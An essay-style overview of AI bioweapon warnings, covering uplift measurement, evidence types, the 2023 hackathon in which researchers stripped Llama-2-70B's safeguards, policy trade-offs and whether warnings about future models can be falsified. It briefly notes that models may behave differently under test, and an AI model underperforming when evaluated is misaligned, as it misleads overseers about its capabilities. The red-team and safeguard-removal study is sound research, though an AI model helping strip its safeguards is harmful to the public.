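# The future-models defense of AI bioweapon warnings and the charge of unfalsifiability

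## AI bioweapon warnings and how they are tested

A biological weapon is a disease-causing organism, or a toxin from one, released deliberately to cause harm. States agreed to ban such weapons in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. Since 2023, AI company executives, biosecurity researchers and some heads of government have warned that AI could let many more people acquire them. Skeptics cite studies in which chatbots added little to what an internet search offers. The usual reply, known here as the future-models defense, is that the warning concerns future AI systems, so the weakness of current ones does not refute it. Critics then charge that the warning is unfalsifiable, because no observation could contradict a claim about unspecified future models.

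In Transformer's February 2026 overview, *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the biosecurity researcher David Manheim said, "AI bio is not one thing, and biorisk is not one thing." Warnings about AI bioweapons differ in which software they concern and who would use it.

### Tools and actors

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) makes the standard distinction between large language models and biological design tools. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn mainly from ordinary text. They can explain a subject to a beginner, help plan a project and suggest why an experiment failed. Sandbrink argues that their main danger is spreading existing abilities to more people. Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data such as protein or DNA sequences. They can propose new proteins or predict what a mutation will do, and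 Sandbrink sees their main danger as raising the ceiling on what an already skilled team could make. More than 50 specialists who met in Washington in June 2025 described the same two dynamics as diffusion and amplification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026).

The people these warnings concern range from novices to state programs. A novice has little or no laboratory training in biology, a trained individual might be a doctoral student or a disgruntled virologist, and state programs already have specialists, money and facilities. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) add organized groups, which can pool skills, and insiders, who can get past checks that would stop an outsider. They expect lone actors to gain information and troubleshooting help but still struggle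 with the physical work. They expect states to gain least in relative terms, though a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms because states already have so much else in place. Sandbrink notes that commanders found the weapons from past state programs too unpredictable to use, and worries that better design tools might change that judgment.

Evidence about one combination of user and tool reveals little about another, but people in this debate often apply it that way. A trial in which novices gain nothing from a chatbot does not show what a postdoctoral virologist would gain. A National Academies of Sciences report concluded that biological design tools could not autonomously produce pandemic-level pathogens, which does not address whether chatbots help beginners. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) contrasts that report's vantage point with that of a RAND Corporation report on biological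 misuse. Warnings can also blur the distinction between tools. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the International Dialogues on AI Safety warned that improving AI capabilities in tasks such as pathogen design are lowering the expertise that misuse requires. This warning links an ability that raises the ceiling on harm to an effect that lowers the barrier to misuse. The two may well converge, as Sandbrink expected, once chatbots can operate design tools for users, but that further claim needs its own evidence.

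How developers release a model also matters. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can copy and alter the model and nobody can recall it. Most widely used chatbots are closed, meaning that people reach them through the company's servers and the company can add safeguards or withdraw access. Many design tools, however, are open. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools. Its researchers examined 57 leading tools in detail and found that 61.5 percent of those they judged potentially dangerous were fully open-source. This gives people who issue warnings a reason to speak early, because nobody can take an open model back if proof of danger comes after publication.

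### Uplift and tacit knowledge

Both sides mostly argue about uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to complete a task with an AI model than with other resources, such as the internet. A chatbot that states a dangerous fact provides no uplift if the user could have found the same fact in a library.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring uplift as a ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is people's performance with the model and H is their performance without it. A value of 1 means the model has no effect, and 5 means a fivefold improvement. If nobody could do the task unaided, H is zero and the ratio becomes infinite, which they would treat as a sign that the model has made the task possible.

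The ratio U can mislead when reported alone. Suppose one novice in 1,000 would succeed with the internet and five in 1,000 with a chatbot. U is 5, but 995 in 1,000 still fail with the chatbot. If trained biologists went from 500 successes in 1,000 to 600, U would be only 1.2, but the model would have added 100 successes per 1,000, compared with four for the novices. Anyone who reports uplift therefore needs to give the baseline success rate and identify the group it applies to.

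The strongest reason to expect low uplift for novices is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people gain by doing and find hard to write down. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig said in remarks quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Sandbrink distinguishes kinds of tacit knowledge that AI might affect differently. "Somatic" knowledge is physical skill, such as the muscle memory of using a pipette, and a chatbot may do little to teach it. "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments that nobody bothered to document but that an expert could put into words. "Communal" knowledge is spread across specialists in several fields. A system trained on a very large literature could plausibly supply some of the weak and communal knowledge.

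Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, suggested to Transformer that people call some of this knowledge tacit only because no one can hold so many scattered facts without years of experience to connect them. If he is right, part of the barrier is a limit of human memory that a model may not share. The need for physical skill would remain, at least until laboratory robots take over more of the handling.

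### Four kinds of evidence

Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks that testers put to a model. They are cheap to run, repeatable, and comparable across models, so they are the natural source for trend lines. Early ones tested textbook knowledge, and by 2023 leading models were scoring near the top of some of them. Benchmarks leave out the user. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) points out that scores do not show whether a novice can get expert-level help from a model or apply it through a long and messy task. Scores can also understate a model's ability if it behaves differently under test.

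In a red-team exercise, experts act as attackers and try to get harmful assistance from a model. Because they can adapt, they find failures that a fixed list of questions would miss, and they test the model's safeguards as well as its underlying ability. Vaccaro and colleagues object that these exercises tend to stop once the model produces harmful content, without testing whether a user could act on it. Red-teamers also seldom report what a motivated person could have done with an ordinary web search, which is the baseline needed to measure uplift.

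An uplift trial supplies that missing comparison. It tests people who have an AI model against a control group who do not, ideally with participants assigned at random. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes that researchers can run such studies on a computer or in a wet laboratory with real materials. Vaccaro and colleagues want a third arm in which the model works alone, to separate collaboration from cases where the person just passes on the model's answer. Of the four kinds of evidence, this one comes closest to answering the question people care about, at least for the participants and tasks in the trial.

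Trials are also slow and expensive. Before the 2026 novice study, which enrolled 153 people, the few studies of hands-on laboratory work had ten participants or fewer, or covered short tasks. One participant at the Washington roundtable said that research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and tested models from 2022. A defender of the warnings can therefore nearly always say, truthfully, that the latest trial did not test the latest model. Chan and colleagues add that uplift figures from written tests, computer analyses and wet-laboratory work measure different things and should not be compared directly.

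Of the four, only expert forecasts address future models directly. A forecaster gives the probability that something will happen by a certain date, and others can score the forecast when that date comes. Until then it is a judgment, and experts' judgments on this subject differ enormously even about the present. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera had two specialists estimate how many people in American academia already have the skill and access to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000, while Michael Montague, who applied stricter conditions, estimated 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how hard one late laboratory step is and whether colleagues would notice. This roughly hundredfold gap carries over into any forecast of how many people AI will add to the total.

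Testers sometimes sort these tests by what they can conclude from the result. In a rule-out test, they conclude from a model's failure that it lacks a dangerous capability. An easy knowledge benchmark can serve this purpose if the testers tried hard to get the model's best performance. A rule-in test is hard and realistic enough that passing it is good evidence that the model has the capability. If a model has passed a rule-out test but never taken a rule-in test, the results don't settle whether it has the capability. Some results also require action. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or government has said that specified protections must apply. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a named action if testers find that a model has a named capability.

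### Why direct evidence is scarce

Researchers have very little record of biological attacks to study, whereas they have a long record of successful and failed cyberattacks. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* draws on a 2015 analysis that listed 24 crimes with biological agents between 1990 and 2015 and 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014. Only one of the 42 incidents killed anyone. Other counts differ, mostly because researchers define the event differently. *From pandemics to preparedness* gives 33 terrorist attacks from 1970 to 2019, while *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear* weapons counts 123 events involving biological agents from 1990 to 2020.

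Such a record could reveal little about AI, as a rough calculation shows. If the underlying rate is one fatal bioterrorist attack in 42 years and attacks occur independently, the chance of a decade without one is about 79 percent. If AI doubled the rate, the chance would still be about 62 percent. A decade without an attack would therefore be weak evidence against the warnings, and even an attack would be weak evidence for them unless investigators could trace what AI contributed.

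The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people in the United States and sickened 17 others. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation* names Bruce Ivins as the sole perpetrator. Ivins was a microbiologist at an Army biodefense laboratory, far from a novice.

The other commonly cited case is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed people with sarin, a chemical weapon, on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had first tried biological weapons. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, describes a group with millions of dollars to spend and a program head who had done doctoral work in virology. It attempted two agents and, as far as anyone can tell, harmed no one with either. Bleek concludes that tacit knowledge matters and that successful bioterrorism is harder than people often portray it. He also blames the cult's bungling as much as the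 difficulty of the task, and cautions that later groups may be less inept. Sandbrink uses the same failure as an example of a gap that an AI assistant might have filled. On Bleek's account, though, the cult would have met another obstacle after each one it cleared, so help with a single step might have changed nothing, and one case is not enough to decide between the two readings.

There are competing explanations for why biological attacks are rare. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, and almost none of the recipients attack anyone. Perhaps few people who want mass casualties have the skill, in which case uplift from AI could be very dangerous. Or perhaps few people with any skill want a weapon that is hard to aim or time and can harm its user, in which case giving more people the skill would change less. Steph Batalis of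 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that the small number of attacks makes it hard to know whether knowledge is the real barrier.

No ethical study can ask volunteers to make a bioweapon, so researchers use proxy tasks, which are harmless but resemble part of the real process. They then have to argue that the resemblance is close enough. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend first checking that performance on a proxy predicts performance on similar safe tasks. Even a good proxy usually covers only one of the stages an attacker would have to complete.

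Researchers keep some of what they learn private. An information hazard is true information whose publication could help someone cause harm, and a detailed account of where a model helped most would be a clear example. Participants at the Washington roundtable suggested publishing general findings and sending sensitive details through protected channels. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* is an industry attempt to sort information in a similar way. Secrecy means that outsiders have to take some of the evidence on trust, and it limits developers too. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote in early 2026 that restricted access to information had limited its understanding of the threat actors and the capabilities that matter.

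The remaining evidence is indirect. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts risks that now have robust empirical evidence, such as harms from AI-generated media, with risks from future capabilities, for which the evidence comes from modeling, controlled laboratory studies and theory.

### The two positions

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI makes intelligence available to people who are malicious but otherwise average. He warned that there may be many such people, and that if they have an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it." He added that people who already have expertise could do more damage. Those who hold this view accept that much of the evidence is incomplete. Sandbrink called the risks largely speculative in 2023 but still thought it prudent to prepare, because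 capabilities might advance quickly and unpredictably.

The skeptics start from the history of weapons programs. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argue that living organisms behave unpredictably at every stage of development, so making a weapon takes skills that come only from long trial and error. They reason that more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded if it were simple. They describe the risk from AI as hypothetical and fear that hype will draw attention from other dangers. The laboratory practitioners whom Olvera interviewed add that AI also makes bombs and cyberattacks easier, so it gives an attacker little new reason to choose disease. Neither group claims that this must always hold. Lentzos and colleagues expect AI to pose other challenges as it matures, and Olvera allows that robots and automated laboratories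 could reduce the skill an attacker needs.

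## The reply that warnings concern future models

The future-models defense took its present form in October and November 2023, during an argument over a small experiment. Gopal and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, asked whether publishing the weights (trained parameters) of AI models would help people who want to cause mass death. The team, which included SecureBio staff, ran a hackathon in which 17 participants had one to three hours to work out how to obtain a virus from a past pandemic. Participants put openly malicious questions to two versions of Llama-2-70B, an open-weight model from Meta: one with its safeguards intact and one that the researchers had altered so that it no longer refused.

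The version with safeguards refused most of the requests. The altered version gave some participants nearly all the key information, though nobody got enough to obtain the virus and only one person came close. Comparing the two versions could show that safeguards offer little protection once the weights are public, but the study could not measure uplift because it had no control group working with a search engine alone.

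Jeff Kaufman, a colleague at SecureBio, wrote in *Public Weights?* (2023) that it was unclear whether the paper's message was that anyone can strip the safeguards from a published model, or that the models of the day, once stripped, already helped with the information needed to cause a pandemic. He thought the team had demonstrated the first point, and he wanted a follow-up that included a group without access to a model to test the second. He guessed that this group would do quite a bit worse, but a prediction market gave that outcome a 17 percent chance.

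Stuart Buck made a harsher version of the same criticism when the team posted the study on an online forum. He pointed out that the researchers themselves had said the information was already in public sources and that the model's false answers had wasted a lot of participants' time. They had also reported that the altered model could guide a user in half an hour if the user could recognize and ignore its mistakes. Buck replied that anyone able to do that must already be expert enough to know the answers.

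One of the study's authors replied that its central claim had never been that Llama-2 was more useful than a search engine, which the author was "quite uncertain" about. The team was "much more concerned about the capabilities of future models," which would make fewer errors and give easier access to knowledge than search does. The author acknowledged that the paper had not made this distinction clear and said the team was revising it. The first abstract had asked whether releasing weights would "help future malicious actors inflict mass death," while the revised abstract applies the word "future" to the models instead of the actors. The revised paper states that current models "arguably have not yet crossed the threshold" at which open release does more harm than good, but that future models will.

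The first abstract already included the sentence "Future models will be more capable," so the team did not invent the claim in response to criticism. But Buck fairly asked why, if the aim was to speculate about much better models, the team had run a small, uncontrolled study of a current one. One author conceded in another discussion that the team could perhaps have made the same case without the hackathon, but said that a demonstration made the point clearer to policymakers. The finding that safeguards can be removed applies to later open-weight models however capable they are, but the hackathon provided no evidence about how capable they will be.

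*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a policy paper that Gopal and colleagues cite, had stated the defense more cautiously. It recommends that developers and governments recognize that some general-purpose models will be too risky to publish, at least at first. In a footnote, Seger and colleagues write that they are not claiming that existing models are already too risky, or making any prediction about the next generation. They claim only that developers need to assess the risks and be willing to withhold a model if the risks outweigh the benefits. Other parts of the paper are less neutral. The abstract refers to models "likely to be developed in the near future" that may pose extreme risks, and the summary describes "nascent dangerous capabilities" that are already emerging. A reader could therefore take the paper as a forecast or as advice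 about procedure. The pseudonymous critic 1a3orn complained that its facts concerned distant models while its recommendations concerned the present.

### The argument in five premises

None of these writers set the defense out formally, but it needs five premises:

1. Current models add little to what a person could do without them.
2. The capability of AI models is rising and will keep rising.
3. The rise will extend to the parts of biology that matter for weapons.
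4. The help that results will remove a real obstacle for some people who would otherwise fail.
5. Protections must exist before the capability does, because nobody can recall open weights and safeguards take time to build.

If all five hold, the weakness of current models gives governments and developers no reason to wait.

**Current models add little.** This premise is a concession that the conclusion doesn't need, since a warning only becomes more urgent if current models already help. The main objection is that "current" refers to different models over time. In 2025 Anthropic said it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, could significantly help people with basic technical training make bioweapons. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a post written soon afterwards, estimates a perhaps 35 percent chance that OpenAI's o3, if testers drew out its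 best performance, had crossed a similar threshold. By then, anyone who still repeated the 2023 concession was granting something that a leading developer would not. The section "What null results on current models show" covers the relevant trials.

**Capability is rising.** Kaufman pointed out that GPT-4 was already significantly better than the model used in the hackathon, and he expected very good open models within a few years. The study's author added that AI companies treat fixing false answers as a priority. Small gains in reliability can matter a lot in a long task. If a project has 20 independent steps and a person gets each one right 95 percent of the time, the whole project succeeds about 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds about 82 percent of the time. A skeptic can answer that a model may become more fluent and knowledgeable without becoming reliable at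 the steps that matter, and that past trends may not continue. "Inferring future danger from capability trends" covers the evidence.

**The rise will extend to weapon-relevant biology.** Defenders argue this from the overlap between helpful and harmful research. One of the hackathon paper's authors challenged skeptics to bet that language models would have roughly no effect on pharmaceutical or general biological research over the next three to ten years. The author suggested that anyone who refused the bet should explain what makes weapons research different. Some supporters of open models accept this. One called the claim that AI is no use for bioweapons "ultimately a losing argument," because AI is becoming useful for so many things, but added that paper and electric light are useful to a weapons maker too.

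Critics would do better to accept the overlap and object that developers can influence which abilities a model acquires, for example by leaving virology papers out of its training data. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* suggests that such filtering might cut the risk from an open model by a factor of two or three, although users could then train the model on the missing papers. Explaining published biology is also a different skill from predicting how a new organism will behave, which Lentzos and colleagues consider the hard part of weapons work. A model could improve at explaining without improving much at predicting. The section on capability trends also covers this.

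**The help will remove a real obstacle.** Buck disagreed with the hackathon team most on this point. He described a biological attack as a chain of causes, with a model's instructions as only one link. Even if a future model gave useful instructions, he wrote, everyone except existing experts might still fail at some other link. Or the other links might already be enough for someone to succeed, and an accurate model might make the work only 1 percent faster. He compared written instructions to teaching his children to scramble eggs, which takes practice however good the recipe is.

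The study's author expected future models to go beyond reciting instructions by suggesting how to acquire skills, acting as laboratory tutors and helping to interpret results. Another reply drew on the team's own early laboratory experience, in which beginners mostly asked how to tell whether an experiment had worked and seldom how to hold a pipette. People usually learn this from a senior student, and Sandbrink calls this kind of know-how "weak tacit knowledge".

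Gopal and colleagues also describe an effect that does not depend on skill. They argue that "[e]ase and apparent feasibility impact behavior," so a model could lead more people to attempt an attack by persuading them that it is possible. Uplift as researchers usually measure it would miss this. If a model doubled the number of attempts and left each attempt's chance of success unchanged, the expected number of successful attacks would double while the uplift ratio stayed at 1. By the same reasoning, widely repeated warnings that AI makes such weapons easy to build could also encourage attempts. Nobody has a test of the claim about motivation comparable to the trials that can test the claim about skill, which are described in "What null results on current models show."

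### Acting before there is proof

The fifth premise concerns policy, and people who agree on the other four still disagree about it. The main reason for acting early, given by Seger and colleagues, is that open release has no "undo" function. A developer can publish a corrected version, but a malicious user has good reason to keep the old one. A developer who withholds a model can still publish it later, and Seger and colleagues note that it may become safe to publish as society's defenses improve.

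In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) make a more general version of the argument, writing that humanity cannot learn from a mistake that permanently ends its prospects, so such risks call for prevention. That reasoning applies less well to biological weapons. Grey and Segerie themselves list engineered pandemics among the catastrophes from which civilization could recover. Governments could learn from a first AI-assisted attack, as they learned from earlier disasters, but millions of people might die in it, and governments would still be unable to recall the model.

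A short calculation shows where the disagreement lies. Let p be the probability that an open-weight model with the dangerous ability appears in a given period, and L the harm it would do if nobody had prepared. Let f be the share of that harm that early protections would prevent, and g the share that people could still prevent if they waited for proof. Let C be the extra cost of acting early. On average, acting early is worthwhile if

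p × (f − g) × L > C.

Defenders of early action stress that L is enormous and that g is small for a model already in circulation. Their opponents can accept both points and still disagree about the other three quantities.

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* gives a rough figure for L. It estimates that open models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only well-guarded closed models had that ability. The estimate assumes an added chance of "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year of a pandemic like COVID-19, to which the post attributes roughly 30 million deaths. A chance of exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires a chance of about a third of a percent, or some chance of worse pandemics. The post calls the figure quite uncertain and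 says that it depends heavily on how many even slightly competent bioterrorists exist.

Suppose the figure is right, p is 10 percent, and early action would prevent half of the harm that later action could not. Acting early would then save 5,000 lives a year in expectation, worth $5 billion to $50 billion at the post's values of $1 million to $10 million per life. If p is 1 percent and early action would prevent a tenth of the harm, the expected saving falls to 100 lives a year, worth $100 million to $1 billion. So two people who agree about how bad a pandemic would be could still reach opposite conclusions about a law because they disagree about p or about how much early action would help.

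Despite the death toll it estimates, the post argues against campaigning to stop the release of such models, at least for people who mainly worry about losing control of much more powerful AI. It declines to advocate releasing them, which it describes as "paying a large tax in blood." But it judges that the benefits probably outweigh the deaths, because open models let outside researchers study AI safety and make the public more aware of what AI can do. It also does not favor restricting models early just to set a precedent. C can therefore include lives as well as money, although the post's judgment depends on its high estimate of a later danger, a roughly 30 percent chance of an AI takeover.

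The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made the more familiar case against early regulation in April 2024. *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* describes how, in 2023, experts warned of "horrifyingly easy" bioterrorism, legislators proposed a federal agency for AI, and some people called for a ban on open-source language models. RAND, OpenAI and a congressional commission then reported little or no added danger from the models of the time. ITIF concludes that the early proposals would not have addressed the biosecurity problem and would have "seriously stifled innovation." It prefers strengthening general biosafety and biosecurity rules, which apply whatever technology an attacker uses.

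In terms of the calculation, ITIF argues that f was close to zero and C was large. The claim about f has some merit, because restricting chatbots prevents little if a would-be attacker can get the same information elsewhere. ITIF supports the claim about C less well, since it gives no estimate of how much innovation a ban would have prevented. Its evidence also has little bearing on p. The RAND conclusion it quotes is limited to the "current generation" of models, and Amodei's 2023 testimony to Congress, which it also quotes, was about the next few years. A precaution can be sensible even if the danger doesn't arrive in the first year.

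Still, ITIF's criticism was fair to some of the 2023 warnings it quotes, which gave no date and which a legislator could easily have taken to describe the chatbots then on sale. A ban on open models that year would have covered Llama-2, which by Gopal and colleagues' revised account had arguably not crossed the dangerous threshold. Anyone who proposes a restriction before the danger exists should be able to say which models it would cover and why it needs to start now.

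Defenders sometimes answer that early rules can be temporary. One of the hackathon's authors argued that even a flawed study justified temporary regulation while researchers developed better tests. Skeptics in that debate said they would worry much less if they believed the rules would loosen once tests cleared a class of models, but they did not believe this. They argued that regulators tend to be risk-averse and that some campaigners wanted the limits on computing power to become stricter over time. If a rule costs the same amount every year and lasts 20 years instead of the intended two, it costs ten times as much as its supporters promised. Supporters could answer this by writing an expiry date into the rule, or by having its limits rise automatically unless new evidence justifies keeping them.

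Part of the dispute is therefore about which mistake people can undo. Nobody can recall published weights, but a legislature can repeal a law, although political habit may keep it in place indefinitely. This difference gives the defenders an advantage, but not a decisive one if other developers publish equally capable models anyway, because one company's restraint would then prevent very little.

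International and state advisers have described the problem without taking a side. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called it the "evidence dilemma": policymakers must often weigh the risks and benefits of coming advances without much scientific evidence, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or even make protection impossible. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adopted the same framing for state policy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that acting too early could entrench ineffective interventions, a concern close to the skeptics' fear that rules will never loosen.

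The demand for evidence can become a way to delay regulation. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, compare it with the rhetoric that protected tobacco companies around 1965 and fossil fuel companies around 1985. The tobacco comparison is limited, because by 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. Tobacco companies were therefore disputing harm that had occurred, whereas skeptics of AI bioweapon warnings are asking for evidence of harm that the warnings' defenders themselves place in the future. Casper and colleagues' recommendation is more useful here. They want the first regulations to produce evidence by helping people identify, study and debate AI risks. Such rules are less burdensome than a ban, and they would give skeptics supporting evidence if the danger turned out to be small.

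*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, divides the risks differently. It rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where the potential harm is severe, but it would defer work on risks that depend on improvements that are not yet foreseeable, because protections are much easier to design once people know how a capability will arise. For biological weapons, this makes the fifth premise depend on the second and third. To justify protections now, a defender has to show that the relevant ability is foreseeable, not just that nobody can rule it out.

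Governments could also wait for proof without waiting for an attack. If closed models reach a dangerous ability before open ones do, researchers could detect it in the closed models and governments could act before an open model catches up. This is probably the best reason to doubt that protections must come before any proof. It holds only if open models lag behind closed ones by longer than it takes to run a trial, agree on what the results mean and put a rule into effect. That can take a long time, given the delay between testing and policy described at the Washington roundtable.

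People can support better screening of DNA orders without agreeing on when, or whether, chatbots will become dangerous. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* recommends much better screening by companies that make DNA to order, including checks on who the customers are. It suggests that screening could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs, though not from later models that could do advanced weapons research. Screening would also work against an attacker who used a library, so it fits ITIF's preference for rules that apply to any technology. The value of restrictions on publishing models, however, depends almost entirely on whether and when chatbots will become dangerous.

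### Undated, dated and conditional warnings

People state the future-models defense in different ways, and the wording determines what evidence could count against it.

An undated warning is a claim that some later model will be dangerous, with no time or level of ability specified. Gopal and colleagues' "Future models will" is an example. Finding that a particular model isn't dangerous doesn't refute such a claim, because the speaker can always point to the next one. The claim could still be true, and it may justify protections that are cheap or useful anyway, such as DNA screening. But a legislator can't use it to decide when a burdensome restriction should begin.

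A dated warning adds a period within which the danger should appear. Amodei's 2023 testimony is the best-known case. Kaufman gave a loosely dated warning, thinking it "pretty likely" that open models would significantly lower the bar to mass harm "within the next few years." A dated claim can be wrong about timing even if the danger is real, so its failure counts against the forecaster's judgment more than against the underlying idea. A dated warning suits a rule that expires unless the forecast comes true.

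A conditional warning is a claim about what will happen if a model has a particular ability. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* makes a warning of this kind, since its estimate of 100,000 deaths a year applies only to open models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Showing that a weaker model is harmless does not refute such a warning. But the warning commits the speaker to a claim that can be tested once a model meets the condition, and it suits an if-then commitment.

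The condition has to name something that testers can measure. Seger and colleagues write that developers should not publish models if they pose significant threats and the risks outweigh the benefits. Few people would disagree, because the condition already contains the judgment in dispute. Testers could measure whether novices with the model complete a specified harmless laboratory task at twice the rate of a control group, though people would still have to argue about whether the task resembles weapons work closely enough.

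A speaker can combine a date with a condition by predicting that an open model will pass a specific test by a specific year. Speakers can also switch between kinds of warning without saying so, issuing a dated one to win attention and replacing it with an undated one when the date passes.

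## The charge that the reply cannot be refuted

People who warn of AI bioweapons invite the charge of unfalsifiability when they drop a predicted date once it has passed, or say the danger will come with the next model whenever a trial finds nothing. Few critics of these warnings appear to use the word "unfalsifiable". They more often complain of hype, advocacy or missing evidence. The most detailed version of the charge is the essay *Propaganda or Science* (1a3orn, 2023). 1a3orn followed up every source that Seger and colleagues had cited on biological weapons, and concluded that nothing in this chain of research, apart from unpublished data held by Anthropic, could have led anyone to report that open models were safe.

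The charge combines a point of logic with several complaints about how people argue. The logic is easier to settle.

### What a claim about some future model rules out

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed that a claim belongs to empirical science only if some possible observation would contradict it. He contrasted two kinds of claim that are not limited to any time or place. A strictly universal claim, such as "all ravens are black," can be refuted by one white raven, although nobody could prove it without checking every raven that will ever live. A strictly existential claim, such as "there are white ravens," can be proved by one white raven, but no number of black ones can refute it, because a white one might be somewhere nobody has looked. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of unicorns, where failing to see one here does not show that nobody could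 see one elsewhere.

"Some future model will let a novice build a pandemic weapon" is an existential claim. If D(m) stands for "model m lets a novice build a pandemic weapon," the claim is

∃m D(m),

which means that D is true of at least one model. Its negation, ∀m ¬D(m), is the universal claim that D is true of none. If testers showed that D was false of the next hundred models, both claims would still be possible, because the hundred-and-first might be different. A single dangerous model would prove the warning and refute its negation. The word "future" excludes models that already exist, but it sets no end date, so the search can never be complete.

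A warning that cannot be refuted is not necessarily false or meaningless. Popper called such claims non-empirical, or "metaphysical," and compared untestable assertions to reports of sea serpents, on which scientists suspend judgment without calling the witnesses liars.

He also applied this verdict only to existential claims that stand alone. Chemists searched in vain for element 72 because the bare claim that it existed gave them little idea what to look for. They found the element, hafnium, after Niels Bohr used his theory of the atom to predict several of its properties. A warning about future models can gain content in the same way if the speaker adds a theory of how quickly models improve and which obstacles they remove. Observers could refute that theory, though they could never refute the bare warning. The five premises of the future-models defense are the start of such a theory.

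### Rewriting the claim so that it can fail

A first step toward making the warning testable is to add a date, as in "By the end of 2028, some model will let a novice build a pandemic weapon." The claim then covers only models that exist by that date, so it will be either true or false once the date passes. But it would be hard to find out which, because no ethical researcher will ask novices to build such a weapon, and a period without attacks may only mean that nobody tried.

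The claim therefore needs a version that researchers can test, such as "By the end of 2028, some model will let novices complete a specified set of harmless laboratory tasks." But "some model" covers many systems, so a defender could answer any failure by saying that the testers chose the wrong one. The speaker can prevent this by specifying the model, for example as the one that ranks first on a named biology benchmark on 1 January 2028, tested with its safeguards switched off.

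Novices might finish the tasks without AI, so the trial also needs a comparison group with the same tasks and time, and with internet access but no AI model. The reason is the "Principle of Substitution" in *Propaganda or Science*, under which a model adds danger only if it supplies information that people cannot easily get elsewhere. 1a3orn adds a "Blocker Principle," which requires evidence that missing information is a significant obstacle. The tasks should therefore include hands-on work, where a novice with good information could still fail.

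Finally, the claim needs a number. Suppose that 20 percent of novices finish with the internet alone, and the speaker predicts that the model will raise this to at least 40 percent. Luck could produce almost any result in a trial, so no result strictly contradicts a claim about chances. Popper proposed that scientists decide to treat extremely improbable results as refutations. Suppose the trial has 200 people in each group and both sides agree beforehand that a gap of less than 10 percentage points counts as failure. If the true rates are 20 and 40 percent, the gap would be that small only about 1 percent of the time. If the model makes no difference, a gap of 10 points or more would appear less than 1 percent of the time. With only 20 people in each group, a true prediction would fail this test nearly one time in five, and its defenders could reasonably dismiss the result.

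The full claim now reads:

> By the end of 2028, at least 40 percent of novices will complete a specified set of harmless laboratory tasks with help from an AI model, compared with about 20 percent using the internet alone. The model will be the one that ranks first on a named biology benchmark on 1 January 2028, with its safeguards switched off. The prediction fails if a trial with 200 people in each group finds a gap of less than 10 percentage points.

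This claim can fail, but people could still argue about what the failure meant. As Popper pointed out, a failed prediction shows that at least one of the assumptions behind it is false, without showing which. A defender could blame bored volunteers, poor training in how to use the model or badly chosen tasks. Some of these explanations might be right. If the speaker has listed the conditions for a fair trial in advance, everyone can at least see when an explanation relies on a condition that wasn't on the list.

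A failed prediction would also refute only the rewritten claim, not the broader claim that some future model will let a novice build a pandemic weapon. The speaker therefore needs to say how much the trial's result would change their position, for example by promising to stop supporting restrictions on models of that class if the prediction fails. Otherwise the prediction could fail in every trial and the speaker could still recommend the same policy. The section "Proposals to tie warnings to capability thresholds" discusses such promises.

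### Missing dates and shifting models

In the discussion below 1a3orn's essay, one commenter wrote that it was very unclear which future systems people in AI safety would allow developers to publish, and that this uncertainty was a large part of what worried supporters of open models. Another replied that it was unfair to treat disagreement about systems that don't exist yet as a point in favor of publishing them, and that if nobody knows which will be safe, that is a reason to find out before anyone does something irreversible. This reply justifies more research, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether its next model is dangerous.

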